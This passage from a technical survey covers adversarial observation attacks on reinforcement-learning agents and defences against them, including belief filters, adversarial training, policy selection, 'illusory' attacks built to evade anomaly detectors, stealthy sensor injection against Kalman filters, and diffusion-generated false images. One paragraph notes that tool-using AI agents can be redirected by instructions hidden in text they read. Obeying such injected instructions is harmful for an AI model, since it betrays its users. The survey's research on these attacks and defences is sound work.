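Another rival does without beliefs altogether. According to Korkmaz, in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, a method published by Li and colleagues in 2024 moves $Q(s, a)$ toward

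$$R(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \Big[ \min_{\hat s' \in B_\epsilon(s')} Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(\hat s', a')\big) \Big].$$

Training uses the true next state $s'$ and assumes the agent receives the observation that leads to the most harmful action in that state, so there is no hidden state to infer. In *RoadRunner*, this method scored 49,700 without an attack and 43,286 under PGD, compared with 44,290 and 42,645 for A3B. However, the method's scores come from its own publication, which used a perturbation limit of 0.02 instead of 0.1.

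## Learning from past observations when the adversary is unknown

The belief rules A2B and A3B assume that an attack is always under way. An agent that doesn't know whether it is being attacked can treat the presence of an attack as another hidden variable to infer. Its past observations are then evidence about both the sensor and the state.

### Inferring the state and the tampering together

Suppose again that an object is on the left or the right with equal probability and does not move. An honest sensor reports the correct side 85% of the time, with independent errors. With probability 0.1, however, an opponent controls the sensor throughout and always reports the wrong side. The agent now has four cases to weigh. After $n$ "left" readings in a row, the prior probability of each case times the probability of the readings is:

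| | Object on the left | Object on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sensor | $0.45 \times 0.85^n$ | $0.45 \times 0.15^n$ |
| Compromised sensor | 0 | 0.05 |

Dividing by the sum of the four entries gives the joint belief, and adding up the left-hand column gives the belief in "left":

$$b(\text{left}) = \frac{0.45 \times 0.85^n}{0.45 \times 0.85^n + 0.45 \times 0.15^n + 0.05}.$$

The next table gives the results. Its last column is for a subtler liar, which reports the wrong side only 85% of the time.

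| "Left" readings in a row | Belief in "left" | Belief that the sensor is compromised | Belief in "left" if the liar imitates honest errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.10 | 0.780 |
| 3 | 0.843 | 0.15 | 0.896 |
| 10 | 0.639 | 0.36 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 0.259 | 0.74 | 0.900 |

Against the constant liar, the agent's belief in "left" rises to about 84% and then falls, dropping below one half at the fourteenth reading. As with the shared fault in the earlier example, a long run of readings that all agree suggests that the sensor is faulty. Here a faulty sensor always reports the wrong side, so the agent concludes that the object is probably on the right.

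A single contradictory reading shows that the sensor is honest, because the constant liar never produces one. After nine "left" readings and one "right", the odds of "left" are therefore about a million to one. After ten "left" readings they are less than two to one, because the agent can't rule out the liar.

A subtler adversary makes the sensor report the wrong side as often as an honest sensor reports the right one. Any sequence of readings is then equally likely from either kind of sensor, so the agent's belief in tampering stays at 10% however many readings it gets. If $p$ is the belief in "left" that a trusting agent would hold, the correct belief is $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$, which can't exceed 0.9. In the tiger problem, opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is more than 10/11 sure where the tiger is. However long the agent listens to this sensor, it will therefore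 never expect to gain from opening a door.

An attack may also start and stop. Sun and colleagues (2025) use a model in which each observation is either the true state or a perturbed one, depending on whether an attack is in progress. The prediction step must then allow the sensor's condition to change too, and a single reading inconsistent with an attack no longer rules out later attacks.

All of these calculations require a prior probability of tampering and a description of what a tampered sensor does. A deployed agent rarely has either, so researchers have looked for ways to use memory without them.

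### Training a recurrent policy against a learned adversary

Kaplowitz and colleagues argue that an agent with memory can outperform any memoryless one by detecting and exploiting patterns in its observations. Zhang and colleagues (2021) had tried to get this benefit through training. Since a fixed adversary leaves the agent with a POMDP, they gave the agent a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network that carries an internal summary from one step to the next. The network learns from the reward alone what to remember, without being told that the errors in its observations are deliberate.

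Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), repeats two steps:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, run the agent on the false observations, and update the agent with PPO.
2. Hold the agent fixed, run it again, and update the adversary with PPO, using the negative of the agent's reward.

The agent learns only from perturbed observations. Zhang and colleagues found that training it on the true states gave worse results. Updates to the recurrent network use up to 100 earlier steps.

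For each version of the method, they trained 21 agents, attacked all of them, and reported the one with median robustness. Each score below is that agent's lowest under six types of attack, which included hundreds of separately trained adversaries. "Smoothness" is a penalty on policies that act differently on neighbouring observations.

| Task | Ordinary training, no memory | Ordinary training, LSTM | ATLA, no memory | ATLA, LSTM | ATLA, LSTM and smoothness |
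|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1224 | 1772 |
| Walker | 1086 | 1259 | 2213 | 3219 | 3239 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2170 | 2485 | 4806 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 | 3765 |

Memory helps little when an agent is trained without an adversary, and in HalfCheetah the recurrent agent did worse than the one without memory. Such an agent had no reason to learn to recognize false observations. With ATLA, memory raises the score in every task, although the gain in HalfCheetah is much smaller than the variation between runs.

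In Ant, where each observation has 111 numbers, most of the improvement comes from smoothness. An agent trained with the smoothness penalty alone scored 2511, compared with 716 for the recurrent ATLA agent. Memory can help with an unsafe policy, but it doesn't fix a neural network that reacts erratically to tiny changes in its input.

The best of these agents had memory and were trained against one attack, but this did not protect them from a stronger one. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested PA-AD on what seem to be the same agents, as their scores without an attack are identical. The score fell from 3239 to 1224 in Walker and from 3765 to 220 in Ant.

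Alternating training also limits the choice of learning algorithm. According to Nakanishi and colleagues, researchers had shown it to work only with algorithms that learn from the current policy's own runs. The adversary learns from runs of a fixed agent, but an algorithm that reuses old experience keeps changing the agent.

### Perturbations that change slowly

In an SA-MDP, the adversary can push an observation as far as possible in one direction and then, a moment later, as far as possible in the other. Real disturbances usually change more gradually. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a limit on the change. If $p_t = \hat s_t - s_t$ is the perturbation at time $t$, the adversary must satisfy

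$$\|p_t\| \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar\epsilon.$$

In most of their experiments $\bar\epsilon$ is one fifth of $\epsilon$, so moving from one extreme to the other takes ten steps. If $\bar\epsilon$ is at least $2\epsilon$, the new limit has no effect.

The limit may not weaken the adversary much. In the earlier corridor example, an adversary that kept the same error left three cells possible forever, while one that changed its error revealed information. Similarly, a steady push to one side may unbalance a robot more than alternating pushes.

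The limit can even make attacks more damaging in practice, because an attacker has to find its attack by learning, and a smaller range of options is easier to search. When Liang and colleagues attacked WocaR, the most damaging attacks they found had $\bar\epsilon = 0.02$, and looser limits led to weaker attacks. The best possible ordinary attack is still at least as strong as the best coupled attack, since the ordinary rules also allow every coupled attack.

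Coupling also lets the agent use its memory to correct later observations. Suppose a position report can be off by up to 1 metre, and the error can change by at most 0.2 metres per step. If the agent passes a landmark that reveals its true position, it also learns the current error. It can then correct the next report to within 0.2 metres, and at least five steps must pass before the report is as uncertain as it was before the landmark. The agent does not need to know why the error arose, but it has to treat the last perturbation as part of the hidden state, as it did with the sensor's condition in the left-or-right example.

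Liang and colleagues train agents for this setting with a method they call GRAD (game-theoretic response approach for adversarial defense). ATLA trains each side against the latest version of the other, so an agent may lose its defence against an earlier opponent. GRAD keeps every version and works as follows:

1. It measures the average score for each pairing of a stored agent with a stored adversary.
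2. It treats these scores as the payoffs of a zero-sum game and finds an equilibrium, which gives each stored policy a probability.
3. It trains a new agent against adversaries drawn from the equilibrium, and a new adversary against agents drawn from it.
4. It adds both to the collection and starts again.

This procedure, known as policy space response oracles, is guaranteed to reach an approximate equilibrium if the number of steps is fixed and there are finitely many actions. The robots in the experiments have continuous actions, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The procedure takes exponentially long in the worst case.

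Across five simulated robots, GRAD's average score under coupled observation attacks was 45% higher than the strongest earlier defence's. Without an attack, GRAD scored about as well as the other defences, which is some evidence against Belaire and colleagues' view that game-theoretic methods can become too cautious. Liang and colleagues did not test A3B, which appeared later.

### Choosing among policies during use

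ATLA and GRAD do all their learning before the agent is deployed. Liu and colleagues object that an agent trained for the worst attack earns less reward than it could when the attack is weak or absent. Their method, Protected, prepares several policies in advance and learns during deployment which one suits the current attacker.

The method measures success by regret, here meaning the reward lost by not having used the best single policy from the beginning. (RAD, in the previous section, uses the same word for a different quantity.) If $J(\pi, \nu)$ is the expected total reward of one run with policy $\pi$ against attacker $\nu$, the regret after $T$ runs is

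$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ J(\pi, \nu_t) - J(\pi_t, \nu_t) \big].$$

The attacker $\nu_t$ may change from run to run. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per run shrinks to zero.

No algorithm can learn efficiently against an unknown adversary if its performance is compared with that of every possible policy. Liu and colleagues prove this with a problem that works like a combination lock. The agent chooses between two actions at each step and earns a reward only if every choice is right, while the attacker always shows it the same uninformative state. The agent can only try one sequence of actions after another, and 20 steps allow about a million sequences. Liu and colleagues note that the result may not apply when perturbations are small and neighbouring states behave alike.

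Protected therefore compares itself only with the best policy in its own small collection. It uses EXP3, a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards:

1. Give every policy the same weight.
2. Draw a policy at random according to the weights, use it for a whole run, and record the total reward.
3. Divide this reward by the probability of having drawn that policy, and add the result to the policy's running total. The division makes up for the fact that some policies get fewer turns.
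4. Make each weight proportional to the exponential of the policy's total, multiplied by a learning rate, and return to step 2.

With $K$ policies and runs of $H$ steps, each worth at most 1, the average regret per run is at most

$$2H \sqrt{\frac{K \ln K}{T}}.$$

For five policies and 800 runs, the bound is 20% of the highest possible reward. With fewer than 33 runs, the bound exceeds $H$ and so gives no guarantee. In the experiments, the algorithm found the best policy within 800 runs, and sometimes much sooner.

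The collection also has to contain a policy that performs well against whatever attacker it faces. Liu and colleagues build the collection one policy at a time. They train each new policy together with an attacker, maximizing how much the new policy outscores the best existing one against that attacker. This selects the attacker against which the existing policies leave the most room for improvement, rather than the one that does the most harm. They stop when the possible improvement is small enough.

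Some problems need a very large collection of policies. Suppose there are two states, each with its own correct action, and at each step the attacker either reports the state truthfully or swaps it for the other. An agent that trusts the report acts correctly when it is truthful and incorrectly when it is swapped. Each pattern of truthful and swapped reports needs a different policy, so a run of ten steps needs 1,024 policies. With fewer, there is some attacker against which the agent loses at least a quarter of one step's reward.

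The robots needed far fewer policies. Liu and colleagues used five, and even three were enough to beat the earlier defences under PA-AD. To check whether the improvement came only from adapting, they also let EXP3 choose among three earlier defences: ATLA, a version of ATLA that trains against PA-AD, and WocaR. The table gives the scores under PA-AD.

| Task | WocaR alone | EXP3 with three earlier defences | Protected |
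|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2579 | 2627 | 2896 |
| Walker | 2722 | 3158 | 5803 |
| HalfCheetah | 4269 | 4328 | 4411 |
| Ant | 3164 | 3246 | 4312 |

Adapting alone adds little, except in Walker. Most of the difference in Walker and Ant comes from the policies themselves. In the other two tasks, Protected's lead is smaller than its standard deviation of about 720. The Walker score is also uncertain. Another table in the same paper gives Protected's median score in Walker as 4239, with the same mean and standard deviation as WocaR's best run, which looks like a copying error.

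Protected can also adapt to an intermittent attack. In Ant, Liu and colleagues switched PA-AD on and off, either at fixed intervals of 100 to 1,000 runs or at random. The weights shifted toward different policies as the attack started and stopped, and the average reward stayed above that of two earlier defences. Protected took about twice as long to train as those defences.

### The objection that adaptation comes too late

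Belaire and colleagues raise three objections to Protected. It needs up to 800 complete runs against the attacker, which doesn't help a self-driving car that crashes in the first run. It changes policy only between runs, although new evidence arrives at every step. Its agents can use past observations, but the method doesn't account for an adversary having chosen them. A3B does, and it needs no adaptation during use.

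Protected also needs to observe its total reward after each run. A robot's developers may be able to measure how far it walked, but an agent whose reward depends on its true position cannot compute that reward from false readings.

The next table gives the scores under PA-AD that Belaire and colleagues report for both methods.

| Task | A3B | Protected, no adaptation | Protected, ten runs | Protected, full adaptation |
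|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2580 | 2210 | 3221 | 2896 |
| Walker | 4931 | 4480 | 5520 | 5803 |
| HalfCheetah | 4478 | 2331 | 4522 | 4411 |
| Ant | 3205 | 3103 | 4186 | 4312 |

Without adaptation, A3B leads in all four tasks, by 92% in HalfCheetah but by only 3% in Ant. With full adaptation, Protected leads by 12% in Hopper, 18% in Walker and 35% in Ant. A3B still leads in HalfCheetah by 67 points, well within the variation between runs.

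Protected is ahead in every task after ten runs, although its 44-point lead in HalfCheetah is not meaningful. The figure of 800 therefore overstates how long the agent is at a disadvantage. Ten runs under attack may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that occasionally drops a box, but they are still too many for a car.

The comparison without adaptation may also be unfair to Protected. EXP3 starts with equal weights, so in its first run it picks a policy at random and may pick one meant for another kind of attacker. A developer who cared only about the first run could instead choose the policy that did best under the strongest attacks in testing. Belaire and colleagues don't report how well that would work.

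Under MAD, A3B beats the fully adapted version of Protected 3370 to 2512 in Hopper and is slightly ahead in HalfCheetah, while Protected leads in Ant and narrowly in Walker. Without an attack, Protected scores higher in every task except Hopper, for example 7095 to 5538 in HalfCheetah.

The exact figures are open to doubt. The PA-AD scores for Protected with full adaptation match those Liu and colleagues had published, down to the standard deviations, so the two methods probably faced different attackers. Belaire and colleagues trained their attackers for 500 runs, while Liu and colleagues trained theirs for at least 5 million steps and kept the strongest of 108.

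Both papers tested WocaR, so its scores give a rough idea of the difference. In Walker, WocaR scored 3895 under the attackers of Belaire and colleagues and 2722 under those of Liu and colleagues, so Protected's lead there may be larger than it appears. In the other three tasks, WocaR scored 3 to 12% lower in the tests by Belaire and colleagues, so the comparison slightly favours Protected.

### Whether intent adds anything to memory

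In the left-or-right example, the agent reached the right conclusion about the constant liar without modeling the liar's motives. It only needed to know how often sensor readings are falsified and what the false readings look like. A recurrent network trained on many episodes, one in ten of them with such a liar, could learn from rewards alone to distrust a long series of identical readings. If the attacks it faces in use resemble those in training, an agent with enough experience gains nothing from modeling the adversary's motives.

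Assuming intent could help an agent facing a new attack. If the agent knows what an adversary would gain from each false reading, it can predict which ones to expect before it has seen any. ATLA's performance collapsed under PA-AD, which shows that agents without such knowledge can fail against an unfamiliar attacker. But these predictions depend on assuming the right motives. An agent that expects an adversary to falsify every reading would be badly wrong about one that imitates ordinary sensor errors, even though both adversaries want to mislead it.

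The comparison between A3B and Protected can't settle the matter, because the methods differ in too many ways. Protected has several policies, receives reward feedback and adapts between runs. Its policies are recurrent only in HalfCheetah and Ant. In Hopper and Walker they depend on the current observation alone, so the method's only memory there is the weights it carries from one run to the next. A3B computes no belief during a run.

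Belaire and colleagues also tested the effect of changing memory alone. Adding it to A3B made similarly little difference in Hopper and HalfCheetah. Removing it from Protected appeared to hurt performance badly, and they conclude that Protected's record of past observations serves as its belief about the adversary. However, the Ant scores they report for this test, including the standard deviations, are the same as those they report elsewhere in the paper for HalfCheetah with memory intact. They also report a loss from removing memory in Hopper and Walker, although the original policies for those environments had no memory.

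A3B still needs to be compared with uniform weights. The comparison would have to use recurrent agents and an attack absent from their training to show what intent adds to memory. No such test seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

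## Observations chosen to mislead the belief itself

An adversary that knows the agent keeps a belief can choose a sequence of observations that leads a sound filter to a wrong belief, even though each observation looks plausible on its own. Whether the agent can detect the attack depends on how the false sequence compares with the sequences it would see without one.

### What observations cannot separate

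Let $h$ be everything the agent has seen and done. Suppose it compares two explanations, $E_1$ and $E_2$, each of which combines a history of true states with a rule for how the observations arose. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid h)}{P(E_2 \mid h)} = \frac{P(h \mid E_1)}{P(h \mid E_2)} \cdot \frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_2)}.$$

If both explanations give every possible $h$ the same probability, the first ratio on the right is always 1, and the odds never change. More observations or a better filter won't help. A recurrent network's memory and any alarm the agent computes from $h$ are both functions of $h$, so they have the same distribution under both explanations.

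The liar in the previous section that imitates honest sensor errors is one example. Only a different prior would help the agent against it. If the agent's prior probability of tampering in the tiger problem were 5% instead of 10%, its belief about the tiger's location could approach 95%, and it would then expect to gain about 4.5 from opening a door.

### Falsified readings in two small problems

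Many cruder false readings still do harm because the agent assumes its sensor model is correct. Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP*, passed an agent's readings through a fixed rule that replaced some or all of them. The rule had no aim and ignored the agent's policy, so it resembled a fault more than an opponent. The agent kept updating its belief as though nothing had changed.

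If the agent believes its sensor is right 85% of the time, swapping a true reading for a false one changes the odds of the true state by a factor of $(0.85/0.15)^2$, or 32.1. Zhang and Zhu derive the same number as the largest possible ratio between the two resulting beliefs.

The table gives their results for a version of the tiger problem in which opening the wrong door costs 20 instead of 100.

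| Rule | Correct readings | Right door, out of 1,000 runs | Average times listened | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 895 | 1.33 | 4.90 |
| Extra noise | 60% | 623 | 1.42 | −3.01 |
| Random reading | 50% | 488 | 5.20 | −9.96 |
| Always false | 0% | 0 | 1.28 | −20.47 |

Readings that are always false do the most damage, although they contain the most information. An agent that knew they were false could listen once, reverse the reading and earn 9. Random readings contain no information and mainly delay the agent, because its belief keeps returning to even odds. In 33 runs, it had not opened a door when Zhang and Zhu stopped it after 50 steps. The harm therefore depends on how badly the readings fit the agent's model as well as on how little information they contain.

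In the second problem, a rover checks rocks from a distance and earns a reward for sampling good ones. Without interference, it sampled 1.34 rocks per run and earned a reward of 23.4. When every check gave a false result, it sampled none and earned 10.0.

An agent could detect all three rules in the tiger problem if it listened for long enough. Two readings from the honest sensor disagree 25.5% of the time. The rate is 48% with extra noise, 50% with random readings and 0% with readings that are always false. But an agent that trusts its sensor usually opens a door after one or two readings, which is far too few to show the difference.

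### Sequences that agree with the agent's model

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies adversaries that try to leave no such difference. Most earlier attacks keep each false observation close to the truth but ignore whether successive observations are consistent with each other. When an agent is balancing a pole on a moving cart, for example, the cart may appear to jump sideways, and an agent that knows how the cart moves can tell that something is wrong.

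An agent that receives only observations can test whether each one is a possible state, and whether it follows from the previous observation and action with the right probability. In an early version of the paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that these tests don't reveal the true states behind the observations.

An illusory attack is one that passes the tests, either exactly or nearly. Let $\rho_0$ be the probability distribution of the agent's observations and actions over a whole run without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution when the adversary uses the strategy $\nu$. The adversary looks for the strategy that most reduces the agent's reward while keeping

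$$D(\rho_0 \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \kappa,$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and $\kappa$ sets how much risk of detection the adversary will accept.

This divergence limits every possible detector. If an alarm goes off in a fraction $\alpha$ of clean runs and misses a fraction $\beta$ of attacked ones, then

$$\alpha \log \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha) \log \frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \le D(\rho_0 \,\|\, \rho_\nu).$$

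Suppose the agent accepts false alarms in 3% of clean runs. If the divergence is 1, no detector can catch more than 69% of attacked runs. If it is 0.1, the limit is 17%. If it is zero, the limit is 3%, which the agent could achieve by sounding the alarm in a random 3% of runs.

Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack with zero divergence a perfect illusory attack, and give a one-step example. The world starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent's reward depends on matching its action to the state. The adversary always shows state 1 as state 2, and shows state 2 as state 1 half the time.

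| True state | Probability that the agent sees "1" | Probability that the agent sees "2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The attack doesn't change the total numbers of "1"s and "2"s, so the agent's estimate of the probability of tampering never changes. If that estimate is 10%, the agent should be 90% sure of state 1 after seeing "1" and 95% sure of state 2 after seeing "2", however many runs it has been through. During an attack, however, every "1" and half of the "2"s are false.

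The adversary does less damage when it stays hidden. The agent's expected reward is 1 without an attack, 0 if the adversary always swaps the two states, and 1/6 under the perfect illusory attack. Always swapping would show state 1 in two thirds of runs instead of one third, a change the agent would soon detect.

Franzmeyer and colleagues prove in the early version that perfect illusory attacks aren't always possible. For example, if the agent knows its starting state and every action has only one possible outcome in each state, it can predict each observation exactly, so any false one exposes the attack.

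### Automated detectors and human viewers

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks in the final version of their paper, which they presented at a conference in 2024. Each agent had a detector that had learned from clean runs how the system normally moves. The detector scored how unusual each step was and raised an alarm if high scores accumulated. The researchers set it to give false alarms in about 3% of clean runs.

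The table compares SA-RL, the learned attack described earlier, with two kinds of illusory attack, learned and perfect. SA-RL and the learned illusory attack had the same perturbation limit, while the perfect illusory attack could make larger changes.

| Task | Reward without attack | SA-RL: reward | SA-RL: alarms | Learned illusory: reward | Learned illusory: alarms | Perfect illusory: reward | Perfect illusory: alarms |
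|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% | −1205 | 3.0% |
| CartPole | 500 | 9.3 | 100% | 11.0 | 3.7% | 30.1 | 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2595 | −1644 | 100% | −241 | 0% | 5.9 | 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 95.6% | −261 | 1.6% | 679 | 3.1% |

SA-RL did the most damage in every task, but the detector almost always flagged it. The detector flagged both illusory attacks about as often as clean runs, or less often. Requiring perfect agreement reduced the damage most in Hopper, where the agent kept 71% of its reward.

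The low alarm rates are stronger evidence of undetectability for the perfect illusory attack than for the learned one. The perfect attack exploits symmetry in how each task starts and then follows the task's real dynamics, so in theory no other detector could do better. The learned attack only approximates the divergence, and Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned its threshold to this detector's sensitivity, so a different detector might catch it. In HalfCheetah the attack caused no alarms at all. This is slightly unusual because some false alarms are expected, but an agent would need about 100 such runs before the lack of alarms became suspicious.

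Franzmeyer and colleagues also count an attack as harmless if it sets off the alarm, because they assume the agent can then do something safe. A factory robot can usually stop, but a car on a motorway may have no safe response even if it detects the attack.

Ten graduate students also watched short videos of two of the tasks. They first saw a clean example and then judged whether each new video showed the same system. They rejected 81% of the SA-RL videos, 32% of the illusory ones and 34% of the clean ones. The difference between the illusory and clean videos is not statistically significant, but with ten viewers who rejected a third of the clean videos, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The CartPole clips were only ten frames long, and the viewers did not know they were looking for attacks.

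### A filter that drifts without an alarm

Control engineers study the same problem in the Kalman filter, where it is called stealthy false data injection. The filter predicts each sensor reading, then corrects its estimate by a fraction $K$ of the residual, which is the difference between the reading and the prediction. A common safety check raises an alarm when a residual is unusually large.

Suppose tampering shifts every residual by a small amount $c$. If $e_t$ is the resulting error in the estimate, then

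$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + K c,$$

where $a$ is the factor by which a deviation in the system grows or shrinks from one step to the next. If $a$ is below 1, the error levels off. If $a$ is 1, it grows by $Kc$ at every step without limit.

For example, suppose a vehicle's position changes at random by about 0.7 metres per step, and its sensor has a standard error of 1 metre. Then $a$ is 1, $K$ settles at 0.5, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 1.41 metres. If the alarm threshold is three standard deviations, shifting each residual by 0.2 metres raises the alarm rate from 0.27% to only 0.30% of steps, but it moves the estimate 0.1 metres further from the truth at every step.

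A better check would add up the residuals over time. The next table shows how often the best possible test for this shift would detect it, at a false alarm rate of 3% on clean runs.

| Steps | Error in the estimate | Divergence from clean residuals | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 metre | 0.1 | 8% |
| 100 | 10 metres | 1 | 32% |
| 450 | 45 metres | 4.5 | 87% |

The agent will eventually detect this attack, but the vehicle may have crashed by then. In an unstable system, where $a$ is above 1, the agent may never detect it. A small shift at the start creates an error that the system's dynamics enlarge, and the later residuals can all look normal. With $a = 1.1$, an initial error of 0.1 metres grows to almost 12 metres in 50 steps.

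The drift can continue only if the false readings move as far from the truth as the estimate does. A limit on each perturbation, like the $\epsilon$ of an SA-MDP, therefore also limits the drift. In the vehicle example, an adversary that can shift a reading by at most 1 metre cannot add more than 1 metre to the filter's error.

### Realistic images of a different situation

Sun and Zheng, who developed the defences that use sets of possible states, left open whether an attacker could exploit the agent's belief. In a 2025 paper on diffusion-guided perturbations, Sun, Zheng and colleagues show that an attacker can. Their attack, SHIFT, produces realistic images of a situation that differs from the true one, with no limit on how much each pixel may change.

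SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O stays close to the real scene but changes a detail that matters for the decision, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. SHIFT-I shows an imagined course of events that fits what the agent has already seen. For example, a car may appear to have passed the crossing before it gets there. Sun and colleagues assume a strong attacker that sees the true states as they occur and has access to the agent's policy and all its defences.

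SHIFT was tested on DP-DQN, which cleans up each screen before acting, and on DMBP, which uses recent history to reconstruct the true state. The table shows average scores over ten runs with an attack at every step.

| Task | No defence, no attack | DP-DQN, SHIFT-O | DP-DQN, SHIFT-I | DMBP, SHIFT-O | DMBP, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 21.0 | −20.6 | −21.0 | −14.0 | −20.6 |
| *Freeway* | 34.1 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
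| *Doom* | 75.4 | −116 | −303 | −185 | −302 |
| AirSim (driving) | 40.3 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

In *Pong*, DP-DQN scores above 19 under PA-AD with a limit of 15 brightness levels, but loses almost every point under SHIFT. In Sun and Zheng's *Freeway* experiments, an agent that walked forward regardless of the screen scored 21.6, which is more than either defence scored under SHIFT-I. Memory gives DMBP some protection against SHIFT-O in *Pong*, but little against SHIFT-I, because the history it relies on is also false.

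When Sun and colleagues limited SHIFT to a quarter of the steps, DMBP recovered to 65.4 in *Doom* under SHIFT-O but still scored −256 under SHIFT-I. The comparison isn't quite fair, because between attacks SHIFT-O shows the agent the true screen, while SHIFT-I keeps showing false screens that are consistent with the earlier ones.

The evidence that SHIFT is hard to detect is weaker than the evidence that it does harm. Two detectors that compare successive screens missed both versions in *Freeway*, but they also missed a one-degree rotation of the whole image. A third, which looks for images made by diffusion models, flagged at least 95% of ordinary generated screens and at most 5% of SHIFT's. Sun and colleagues call this an initial investigation, and they did not train the detector on examples of the attack. They also report that SHIFT's images score as more realistic when measured with an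 autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal screens. But SHIFT uses this kind of autoencoder to adjust its images, so a good score is unsurprising.

Sun and colleagues argue that attackers face a trade-off because no current attack fully achieves three goals at once: changing the meaning of the scene, fitting the agent's history and staying close to the truth. A pedestrian who vanishes between two frames creates an inconsistency that a good filter might detect. An imagined journey avoids this inconsistency, but a single look at the true scene would expose it. The trade-off is a pattern among existing attacks, and a better attack might avoid it.

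Agents that use software tools face a related problem, because they read web pages, emails and database records that other people can write. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of 206 works, Mostafavi (2026) describes such agents with an adversarial POMDP in which unchecked observations make the agent's belief diverge. Its four listed contributions are a formal model, a taxonomy, a threat analysis and a defence design, and none is a measurement of this divergence. Unlike a sensor reading, text can also contain instructions, so an attacker may be able to redirect the agent without giving it any false belief about the world.

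### Trusted channels, test actions and randomness

The limit on what observations can separate applies only if the adversary controls all of them. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend "reality feedback" channels, which designers protect against interference. Such a channel doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose the liar that imitates honest errors controls the main sensor, which has brought the agent as close as it can to a belief of 0.9 that the tiger is on the left. A second sensor is right only 70% of the time, but the adversary can't alter it. If it also reports "left", the odds rise from 9 to 1 to 21 to 1, and the agent expects to gain 5 from opening the right-hand door, which the main sensor alone could never have justified.

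A trusted channel helps even if it is available only occasionally. In the vehicle example, the estimate is 5 metres off after 50 steps. A single trusted reading with a standard error of 1 metre would then differ from the filter's prediction by about 3.5 standard deviations on average. The second channel must be independent, however, because agreement between the two sensors proves little if the same intruder can reach both.

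The agent can also act to find out whether its observations are real. A recording, such as old footage fed to a security camera, doesn't respond to what the agent does. If the agent moves left or right at random and the recording has a one-half chance of matching each move, the chance that it matches ten in a row is only about 1 in 1,000. The moves must be unpredictable, or the attacker could prepare a recording that matches them. But this test fails against an adversary that sees the agent's actions and simulates their results, as the perfect illusory attack does. SHIFT-I uses the agent's latest action between attacks but ignores it at the steps it attacks, so the false image may not match the agent's move and the test might expose the attack.

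Other actions help without any observation, because they bring the world into a known state. In a corridor of five cells, where every move succeeds and moving into a wall has no effect, four moves to the left put the agent in cell 1 wherever it started. The adversary can't prevent this by lying about the agent's position. Not every problem has such a sequence of moves. In the three-state cycle, moving on always leaves the agent just as uncertain about its position as before.

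Randomness can also limit the harm when the agent can't learn the truth, as the coin toss does in the three-state example. Randomised smoothing uses randomness differently, adding noise to each observation before the agent acts so that a small perturbation has less effect on the action. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested smoothing against the SA-RL attack and measured the damage as a percentage of the worst possible. With a perturbation limit of 0.05, smoothing reduced the damage from 85% to 50%. With a limit of 0.2, the damage fell only from 87% to 72%, because the noise was too small to hide the larger changes. At the smaller limit, smoothing also increased another attack's damage from 3% to 64%.
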